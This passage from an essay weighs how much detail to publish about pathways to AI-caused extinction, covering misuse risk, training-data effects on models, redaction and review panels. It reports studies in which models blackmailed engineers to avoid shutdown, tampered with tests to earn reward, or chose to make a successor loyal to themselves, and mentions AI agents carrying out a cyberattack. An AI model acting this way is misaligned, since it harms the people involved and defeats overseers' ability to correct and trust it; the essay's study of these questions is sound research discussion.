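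The models in the trial were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer ones, which are considerably more capable. Swoboda and colleagues warn that language models can gather and explain expert knowledge, and so greatly increase the number of people who could misuse it. The safety of a published causal account depends on leaving out operational detail that an untrained reader couldn't work out. If a newer model can supply that detail, the account becomes more useful to an attacker, and the author can't take it back.

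The need for practical skill also protects people less in some areas than in others. A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face themselves. A reader might therefore need less skill and equipment to act on a published account of how to disrupt a country's infrastructure than on one about a disease.

Suppose better AI raises the number of people who could act on a scenario from 8 to 8,000. If publishing the scenario added a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each of them, it would add 0.008 to the total risk, or 80 times the assumed safety benefit. But a model that can fill in the missing steps may also be able to suggest the scenario itself. People who want to cause a catastrophe would then have less need for a published account, and publishing it might add far less than one in a million to the risk from each of them.

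## How a published pathway could speed AI development or affect AI models

A published pathway could also cause harm through people who don't intend any. Some readers of extinction scenarios are AI developers, and AI companies train their models on internet text that includes these scenarios.

A pathway in which AI causes human extinction has to include how the AI becomes powerful enough and what it does then. The second part is of little use to AI companies, since knowing how people might die doesn't help anyone build a better model. But companies could use a detailed and correct account of how AI becomes powerful as a research plan.

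Extinction scenarios seldom include a method for building the AI they describe. One forum author, replying to critics who saw no route from chatbots to extinction, described how a superhuman AI might gain control of the economy and then kill everyone, but assumed that somebody would build the AI. The author wrote that if they knew exactly how to turn a system like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, into a strongly superhuman one, they would probably do that instead of writing the post.

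A working method for building superintelligence is unlikely to appear in a public warning, because whoever finds it could profit more by using it. This makes publishing a pathway to extinction less worrying, but also limits how persuasive the pathway can be. If it starts after superintelligence has been built, it gives skeptics no reason to believe that anyone can build it. A working method would convince them, but it would also be the most dangerous thing to publish. Trends are safer evidence. The curve behind AI 2027's dates, even if it is flawed, gives readers a reason to expect more capable AI without revealing how to build it.

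### Giving away a technical idea

In one of their stories, Critch and Tsimerman say in a single sentence that AI companies learn to automate most of their own research, and they don't explain how. AI 2027 spends much longer on this step, but researchers had already published most of the techniques it mentions.

Technical research is more likely to reveal something that speeds AI development, and MIRI took this risk very seriously. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Soares and his colleagues announced that they would no longer share their research results outside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall.

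MIRI's researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment that developers use to train today's AI. It had to work on an equally wide range of problems but produce systems that people could understand and direct. Finding one might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI worried that such side effects are hard to predict, and wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to publish.

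This caution predated the policy. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, wasn't dangerous before releasing it. By her account, logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

Nobody outside MIRI can easily tell whether the secrecy prevented anything. Yudkowsky and Soares later felt that their research had failed, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, arguing that if safety research can't go faster, AI development has to go slower. Research that fails to make AI safe could still contain an idea that makes it more capable, so the failure doesn't prove that the secrecy was pointless. But the secrecy made the research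 harder to judge. Soares had already admitted that the case for the research's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations.

MIRI's reasons apply to an extinction pathway only if it contains a technical idea that AI companies lack. These companies employ many people to look for such ideas, so an outsider is unlikely to supply one by accident.

### Advertising the prize

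Even a warning with no technical content can attract people to AI. Anyone who argues that AI could overpower humanity is also arguing that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some readers will find that power more interesting than the danger.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The forum discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists Altman's post as a possible case. It also lists *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays that predicted superintelligence by about the end of the decade and may have encouraged countries to race for it.

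Altman was in a good position to know why he and others started OpenAI, so his post is decent evidence that warnings influenced some important people. He was less well placed to know about DeepMind's early funding. He also may have enjoyed the irony of calling one of his industry's fiercest critics its greatest asset.

Even if all of it is true, the warnings may not have made powerful AI arrive much sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they led a company to start three years early, and that it made an important advance six months before a rival would have. The warnings then brought the advance forward by six months, or by more if the rival also existed because of them.

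Letters and pitches to investors from the time would help to settle this, because they would show what reasons founders and funders gave before anyone knew who would succeed. People's memories of a success are less reliable. The timing of investment would also help. If the money came after a warning but before AI could do anything impressive, the warning probably mattered, whereas money that came after a technical breakthrough would probably have come without the warning.

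Researchers could also compare companies whose founders had read the warnings with companies whose founders hadn't. If the second group were only a few months behind, the warnings probably didn't speed up the whole field by much, unless that group was keeping up by copying the first. No published study seems to have attempted this, so the claim that the warnings sped up AI development rests mainly on people's recollections. Any estimate would also have to count the people whom the same warnings drew into safety research.

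A more detailed account of how everyone dies would probably have made little difference to these investors. The general claim seems to have been enough, as with the warnings that caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Detail about how a company reaches superintelligence might matter more. A scenario in which one company automates its research and soon gets far ahead of every rival could make an investor or a government want to own that company.

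### The idea that warnings could shape the models

An account of what a dangerous AI does may affect the models developers train, even if developers learn nothing useful from it. Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers reward it for behaving like a helpful assistant and for solving problems.

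Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that a model that learns during pretraining to predict articles about powerful AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned AI has aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend.) He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, so that a large company could then try the best ones. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

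Blackmail is the best-known possible example. In 2025 Anthropic put models from many companies, including its own Claude, into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now mainly blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

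The explanation is plausible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in other companies' models, which the explanation would account for because those companies train on much of the same internet text. But they also use similar training methods, and an AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* also acknowledges that Anthropic needed to improve its safety training as well. To find out what the text contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same.

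### Documents about a model that cheats

Anthropic had tried something similar in 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of its task, for example by tampering with a program's tests instead of writing a program that passes them.

The team had an AI model write two collections of documents, one describing a Claude that always cheats when it gets the chance and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no demonstrations of it. The team then trained models on one collection or the other and gave them tasks in which cheating was tempting.

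In the largest model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after the documents about an honest one. In a separate model called Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. However, one fairly large model didn't cheat more often after the documents about a cheating Claude, and the team didn't know why.

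Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to tamper with tests, which had been rare even at their worst, fell to about zero. Deceptive behaviour also returned to normal, except that one method left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Some subtler effects, such as a tendency to agree with the user's political views, weakened but remained.

In a further, less reassuring test, the team took models that showed little tendency to seek rewards after post-training and trained them again on tasks that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those earlier trained on text about a cheating Claude were much more likely to reason about how to get the reward. Post-training may therefore have hidden part of the tendency without removing it.

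The documents about a cheating Claude came to 149.9 million tokens, or pieces of words, roughly the text of 1,000 books. Hu and colleagues also trained the models on all of them together at the end of pretraining, when the documents would have an unusually strong influence. They presented the work as preliminary and didn't think it showed an immediate danger from the models of the time.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

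*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the way models normally encounter such text. It compared four small models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

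The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between a good action and a bad one. They had written artificial documents about 2,671 of these situations. They held out another 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

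| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The accounts of bad behaviour had only a small effect that didn't carry over to other situations. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect confusion as much as misalignment. The accounts of good behaviour had a much larger effect that carried over to other situations.

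The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that existing text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI along with the hostile kind, so the result doesn't show that warnings caused the harm.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour. But the model that had read extra accounts of bad behaviour now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They did find a lasting increase in bad choices when they added the documents in some other ways, such as only late in pretraining.

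The effects of post-training may also wear off. An earlier forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models trained further on harmless material drifted back towards the tendencies they had before post-training.

The experiments tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and repeating the training to measure how much the results varied by chance was too expensive. They also left out some post-training methods that leading companies now use. The results show that post-training can weaken the effect of what a model has read, but not how much of that effect would remain in a leading company's model.

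### Extinction scenarios as training text

Neither team tested what a model learns from an extinction scenario. Tice and colleagues used AI 2027 only as a source of ideas for their questions. In one passage, an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. An AI model used this passage to write a question about whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to oneself.

For each such situation they covered, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the bad choice. Training on all of those documents gives a model much more concentrated exposure to that choice than training on a single long scenario that spends one paragraph on it.

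The researchers also tested fiction, but only stories with friendly AI. They added AI characters to old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn a happy and steadfast AI companion, for example. Training on these stories improved behaviour much less than training on documents about situations like those in the test. If stories about bad AI work the same way, a dramatic story about extinction may influence a model less than a dry article about what AI assistants tend to do. Nobody seems to have tested this, or compared the effects of training on a bare warning with those of training on a detailed pathway.

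Some details of a scenario might affect models more than others. The AI 2027 team wrote in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that an expert they consulted was more worried about texts that name a real model, as Anthropic's documents named Claude, because a later model might take the description to be about itself. The team also thought a model might identify with the AI in their story if the story proved eerily accurate, though they didn't expect it to. If the team is right, the most accurate scenarios would be the riskiest for models to read.

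### Whether to change the writing or the training

The AI 2027 team thinks post-training matters much more than any text a model is trained on beforehand, and will matter even more as companies spend more on it. They point out that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It also seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon both on the internet and among fictional robots.

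One reader of their reply objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. The reader gave the example of chatbots that encourage people's delusions, as a flattering villain in a play might. This objection is particularly relevant to extinction because developers can't give a model practice at being superintelligent before it becomes superintelligent.

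The team also called anything they write "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a scenario is 40,000 tokens long. In a training set of 500 billion tokens, about the size that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining, it would make up

40,000 ÷ 500,000,000,000 = 0.000008%.

Reaching 1% of the set would take 125,000 scenarios of that length, and adding roughly that share of accounts of bad behaviour raised the share of bad choices by only six percentage points. However, people also summarise and argue about a famous scenario, so it can lead to far more text on the internet than it contains itself. The percentage may also be the wrong measure, because Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents could influence a model however large the training set is.

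*Consider keeping your threat models private* cites Anthropic's experiment as a reason for some restraint. It advises limiting public discussion of threats that are very new, hard to think of or particularly catastrophic, and being open about the rest. This distinction is sensible because one more story about a murderous AI adds almost nothing to the thousands that exist, whereas a new idea may appear in only one place. But a capable enough model might still think of the new idea on its own.

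Turner doesn't want people to stop writing about misaligned AI. In a note added to his essay, he asked readers to change how companies train AI, "not human conversations", and doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. He conceded to one reader that public discussion will do some harm if the effect is strong and most companies do nothing about it. Another reader pointed out that if ordinary text can make AI misaligned, developers need to know, and nobody can tell them without writing about misaligned AI.

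Companies could filter out the worrying text before training. This method is crude, since the filter Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Some of Turner's readers worried that a model that knew nothing about how AI goes wrong would be less useful for preventing it.

Adding accounts of good behaviour avoids that problem and worked better in the experiment. In many of those accounts, the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model can learn about the danger and the right response together. However, adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. In a related study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules their developers wanted them to follow. This substantially reduced misbehaviour of the kind Anthropic had found in its blackmail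 tests.

On present evidence, a company that added a modest amount of such text would probably do more good than everyone who writes extinction scenarios could do by not publishing them. But someone who publishes a new pathway can't know whether every company that trains on it will add such text.

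## How much detail to publish, and whom to show the rest

An author who has worked out a route to extinction has options between publishing all of it and publishing nothing. They could publish the causal account and show the operational detail only to a few people who can check it, or publish only the reviewers' verdict. The right choice depends mostly on what the author wants the pathway to achieve.

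### The least detail that serves each purpose

Showing that extinction is possible requires a causal account in which every step could happen. Readers can often check the steps against public facts. RAND's team did this for nuclear weapons without needing to know how an AI would launch them. Operational detail matters when people disagree about whether a particular technique works. For example, Wein and Detlefsen disagreed about what milk processing does to a poison, and a general description of the dairy industry couldn't have settled their disagreement.

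Estimating a probability takes more detail, because the reader also needs the alternatives and some idea of how likely each step is. But Carlsmith named no weapon in his premises, and Soares could still dispute them one at a time. Forecasters can also give a number without publishing their reasons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 people with strong forecasting records estimated various risks to humanity. The organisers worried about information hazards, so they moved a question about engineered and natural pathogens from the main tournament to a separate survey. That was a reasonable compromise, but readers get an average with little of the argument behind it.

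Winning public support takes the least detail. The experiments on persuasion suggest that people respond to vividness, to causes they hadn't thought of and perhaps to real events. None of these requires operational detail. Officials are harder to satisfy. One professor who sympathised with people working on biological risks couldn't see how they expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

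For safeguards, it depends on the safeguard. A government can decide to halt AI development before research becomes fully automated on the strength of a causal account. Buying equipment is different. The author of a forum essay on secrecy in biosecurity calculated the cost of giving powered respirators to 1% of the world's population:

80,000,000 × $500 = $40 billion.

The respirators would also last only about five years. Before spending that much, somebody in government should know which threats they would stop.

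| Purpose | What to publish | What reviewers need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that extinction is possible | A causal account | The same account, plus operational detail if a step depends on whether a technique works |
| Estimating how likely it is | A causal account, the known alternatives and a probability for each step | Operational detail for any step whose probability depends on it |
| Winning public support | The outcome claim, a short causal account and any real events that resemble its early steps | The causal account, to make sure it is sound |
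| Choosing a general safeguard, such as when to halt development | A causal account | Usually the same account |
| Building or testing a particular safeguard | The result, once somebody has fixed any weakness | Operational detail |

So a causal account is enough for most of what people want from a published pathway. The exceptions are narrow technical questions, which a few people can answer in private.

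### A paper that leaves the methods out

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki described the conditions under which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but deliberately left out how anybody would do the harm. Their typical chain begins with a dangerous use or failure of AI that has effects in the real world. Those effects spread and are not stopped, causing a catastrophe across civilisation. Civilisation then fails to recover, and the result is extinction or another permanent loss.

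Some of their conclusions are just as strong when the methods are left out. Their central thesis is that AI could cause such a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, and a reader can accept that without knowing the methods. The same is true of their point that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the whole chain.

They lose much more when a reader asks how strong the barriers are. Their chain has six links, and they argue that each needs its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader thinks each link has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have, and another reader thinks 90%. The whole chain then has a probability of

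0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% for one reader, and 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% for the other.

Both readers could agree with nearly everything in the paper.

The paper's treatment of control has the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to restrain them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control.

They argue that trouble may be growing if capability rises faster than control, but concede that there is no agreed way to measure either. The gap between capability and control therefore helps organise questions, but a government can't use it to determine whether it is safe to continue.

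However, leaving out the methods explains only part of this vagueness. The two authors also chose not to estimate the probability of extinction or how often each barrier might fail, and they could have estimated both without helping an attacker. A paper can be much more definite than this one without giving operational detail. Carlsmith put numbers on his premises, and government testers publish how far AI models get in a simulated network attack without publishing instructions for a real one.

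A published account that leaves out details can't show that a particular defence would fail against a particular attack. If the argument for extinction depends on that claim, whoever makes the argument needs a way to let someone check the claim.

### Publishing with the dangerous parts removed

One option is to publish the whole analysis with the dangerous passages blacked out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made this one of the 65 criteria by which they judged 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks. To meet the criterion in full, a company must publish a risk model (an account of how harm could come about) for every kind of risk it considers, with "potentially dangerous information redacted". It must also publish the models it decided not to prioritise, its methods, the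 experts it used and a list of its scenarios. A separate criterion covers whether independent experts have reviewed the models and are accountable for their opinions.

The table gives the scores for both, along with each company's score for how it would reduce the risks.

| Company | Publishing risk models | Independent review of them | Measures to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 20% |
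| xAI | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 27% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| G42 | 10% | 50% | 24% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 23% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 28% |

None of the 12 companies scored above 50% for publishing its risk models. Stelling and colleagues singled out xAI as the only company to publish an actual risk model in its framework. xAI broke the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Meta published scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. No company published a probability or severity for its risk models, so readers can't tell how serious each company thinks its listed risks are.

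As the last column shows, companies that publish more do not necessarily do more to reduce the risks. xAI tied for the best score on publishing but scored worst on measures to reduce the risks, while Microsoft published no risk models and came third on those measures.

These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks promise, not how good the promised work would be, and a company may do more in private or less in practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, so its scores describe the older version.

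Redaction also makes a pathway harder for readers to judge. Suppose a company publishes five steps, blacks out the fourth and writes that an AI model could help with it. The whole pathway may depend on that step, and the public can't tell whether the blacked-out text describes a careful experiment or a guess. A redacted pathway is much stronger evidence if an independent reviewer has read the missing part, but five of the companies scored zero on this kind of review.

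Withheld details also have to reach the people who need them. In late 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that two journals leave key methods out of two studies of bird flu. Public-health researchers with a good reason to see the methods were supposed to get them separately. Setting up a system for deciding who qualified proved difficult, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication partly for that reason. The advisers then changed their minds after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Anyone who plans to redact a pathway should decide who will hold the withheld details and who can request them before announcing the redaction.

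### A warning about something nobody could yet make

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, as a left glove mirrors a right one. Because immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria, and that the bacteria could spread widely. Nobody had made any, and the scientists thought it would take at least another ten years.

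Their warning was a detailed causal account of a danger that didn't exist yet. The obvious drawback of publishing it was that it told every reader a mirror cell might be extraordinarily harmful. But nobody could make one soon, since it would take a lot of money and several scientific advances, and the scientists stressed that there was still time to prevent the danger. Researchers whose work might lead to a mirror cell most needed the warning, because they couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up after studying the risks.

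The authors also wrote that they had been sceptical at first, and they asked other scientists to look for mistakes. They couldn't have done that if they had stated only the outcome, because an immunologist needs something specific to dispute, such as a chapter on immune systems.

In 2025 researchers, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about how much related research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules might make useful medicines. It is too early to tell whether the warning prevented anything, since nobody would have made a mirror bacterium by now anyway, but it did start a debate among the relevant people years before the danger could arise.

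Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will rediscover a dangerous idea in ten years even if its author keeps quiet. Over the next 30 years, attackers would then know about it for 20 years, compared with 30 if the author publishes today. If every year is equally dangerous, publishing raises the risk from attackers by half, but it also gives defenders ten more years to prepare. With mirror bacteria, the extra time was almost no use to attackers, who couldn't have built them, and was valuable to everybody else.

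Nobody today can carry out a pathway that needs superintelligent AI, so there is a good case for publishing the causal account early. The case for keeping a pathway private is much stronger when a small group could attempt it with existing tools, because publishing it gives attackers as much time to act as defenders have to prepare.

Hardly anyone had a financial stake in mirror bacteria, so researchers could give them up easily. AI companies will be much more resistant to giving up their most valuable product, however good the account of the danger is.

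### When the evidence is secret

If authors keep the dangerous parts private, they are asking other people to believe something they can't check. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how this feels to a newcomer interested in biological risks. Non-experts are told to stay away from the subject, and the cry of "Info hazard!" ends the discussion without anyone explaining why, because the explanation might be hazardous too.

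The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised such appeals. He thinks that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often worries about extinction, tend to exaggerate the risks. In his view, an initially implausible claim needs extended argument, and readers should keep giving it a low probability until someone supplies that argument. By this standard, someone who calls the argument too dangerous to share may be sincere but hasn't given anyone a reason to believe the conclusion.

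Thorstad seems right that secrecy shouldn't make a claim more credible. A critic fairly replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. The numbers below, all invented, help show how much weight a secret should carry.

Take a reader who gives a probability of 0.3 that a workable pathway to extinction exists. Someone then announces that they know of one but can't reveal it. If workable pathways exist, there is a 0.5 chance that somebody makes this announcement. If none exists, the chance is still 0.4, because people can be mistaken, can exaggerate, or can fail to notice a flaw that nobody else has had the opportunity to point out. The reader's new probability is

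(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.35.

If independent reviewers as strict as those in the earlier example read the secret pathway and confirm it, the probability rises to 0.72, as it did there. The public loses nothing by not seeing the pathway, as long as it can trust the reviewers.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if a workable pathway exists | Chance if none exists | A reader who began at 0.3 | A reader who began at 0.01 |
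|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone claims to hold a secret pathway | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.012 |
| Independent reviewers confirm one | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.057 |
| Nobody publishes one, in a field where authors usually withhold | 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.009 |
| Nobody publishes one, in a field where authors usually publish | 0.3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The last column is for a reader who starts out nearly as doubtful as Thorstad might be. After the review, this reader considers the danger almost six times as probable as before, but still puts it below 6%. Publishing the pathway and having it pass the same review would have had the same effect, so secrecy isn't what keeps the estimate low.

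The two rows about silence show that withholding pathways makes it harder to learn that the danger is smaller than feared, a drawback that defenders of secrecy seldom mention. Sceptics sometimes point out that nobody has published a convincing pathway to extinction. That would lower the reader's probability from 0.3 to 0.11 in a field where authors usually publish, but it lowers it only to 0.28 where they usually withhold.

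The quality of a review depends a lot on who the reviewers are. In 2003 the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq partly with secret intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Many people with access to that intelligence believed it, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Officials who already expected to find weapons judged the evidence poorly. A panel on pathways to extinction should therefore include people who doubt that any pathway works, and somebody should pay them for their time.

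The panel should also publish how many pathways it reviewed and how many it rejected, but not which ones passed. A statement that at least one of ten pathways passed would give the public nearly all the evidence and tell an attacker very little.

Even a good panel is small, and thousands of readers may notice something that six experts miss. The academy learned about the changes in milk processing only when Wein's paper was about to come out. This is a reason to publish as much of the causal account as possible and leave only the rest to private review.

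People also keep secrets for reasons other than preventing an attack. A grant-maker in biosecurity replied to the forum essay on the subject that much of the field's secrecy had causes such as the time it takes to write things up, relations with donors, and worries about publicity. Those may be good reasons, but none of them is an information hazard. An author who withholds something should at least say which kind of reason applies.

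### When anyone can publish

So far the author has been one person, but often several people know about the same danger, and any of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups like this, in which everybody wants what is best for everyone but each person acts on their own judgment. It shows that such a group will act more often than it should, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

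It happens because the most optimistic person decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a certain pathway would do more harm than good, and that anyone who considers it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If one person knows about it, there is a 5% chance that it gets out. If n people know and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

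1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 20 people that is 64%, even though all of them are careful and well-meaning. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who have read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the winner is whoever valued the item most highly. Someone who alone wants to publish a pathway should wonder whether they have made the same kind of error. They may have noticed a benefit that the others missed, or they may have underestimated the harm by more than anyone else did.

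Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. It discourages people from acting alone. A group could discuss the question before anybody acts, vote on it, or agree to defer to the prevailing view. In the example of the 20 people, requiring at least two to think publication safe would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 64% to 26%. Requiring a majority would cut it to nearly zero. Finding one like-minded friend is therefore only a modest safeguard, and an author does much better by asking several people and deciding beforehand how many must agree.

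*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a serious weakness in a general rule for society. It matters less for operational detail, because publishing it by mistake can kill people and can't be undone, while an author who withholds it by mistake can still publish it later.

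But conformity can lead a group to publish too little. Suppose that publishing a pathway would be good, that each of the 20 people has a 60% chance of realising this, and that any one of them can veto it. Its chance of being published is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Because the most pessimistic person decides, the group will withhold nearly everything, including pathways whose flaws any outside expert would have spotted.

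Shared caution can protect a weak claim. Everyone in the group believes the danger is real, partly because everyone else does, and nobody outside can test it. The essay on biosecurity suggests that something like this was happening in that field. Newcomers deferred to a few senior people, whose reasons they couldn't ask about, and some came to treat a short list of approved projects almost as gospel. One was asked whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as though the field offered nothing else.

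Experts disagree about how to balance openness and secrecy. The biosecurity specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* variously advise discussing threats more openly, limiting secrecy so that others can help solve problems, and handling information sensitively for the sake of diplomacy. They may disagree partly because they have different kinds of information in mind.

A sensible compromise is to apply the principle of conformity only to operational detail and leave people free to argue about everything else. Nobody should need a colleague's permission to call a causal account implausible or to ask how many reviewers have seen the withheld part. A critic who can't make an objection without revealing something dangerous can take it to the same reviewers. A group that withholds a pathway could also record its reasons and set a date to review them, because by then the danger may have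 passed or someone else may have published the pathway.
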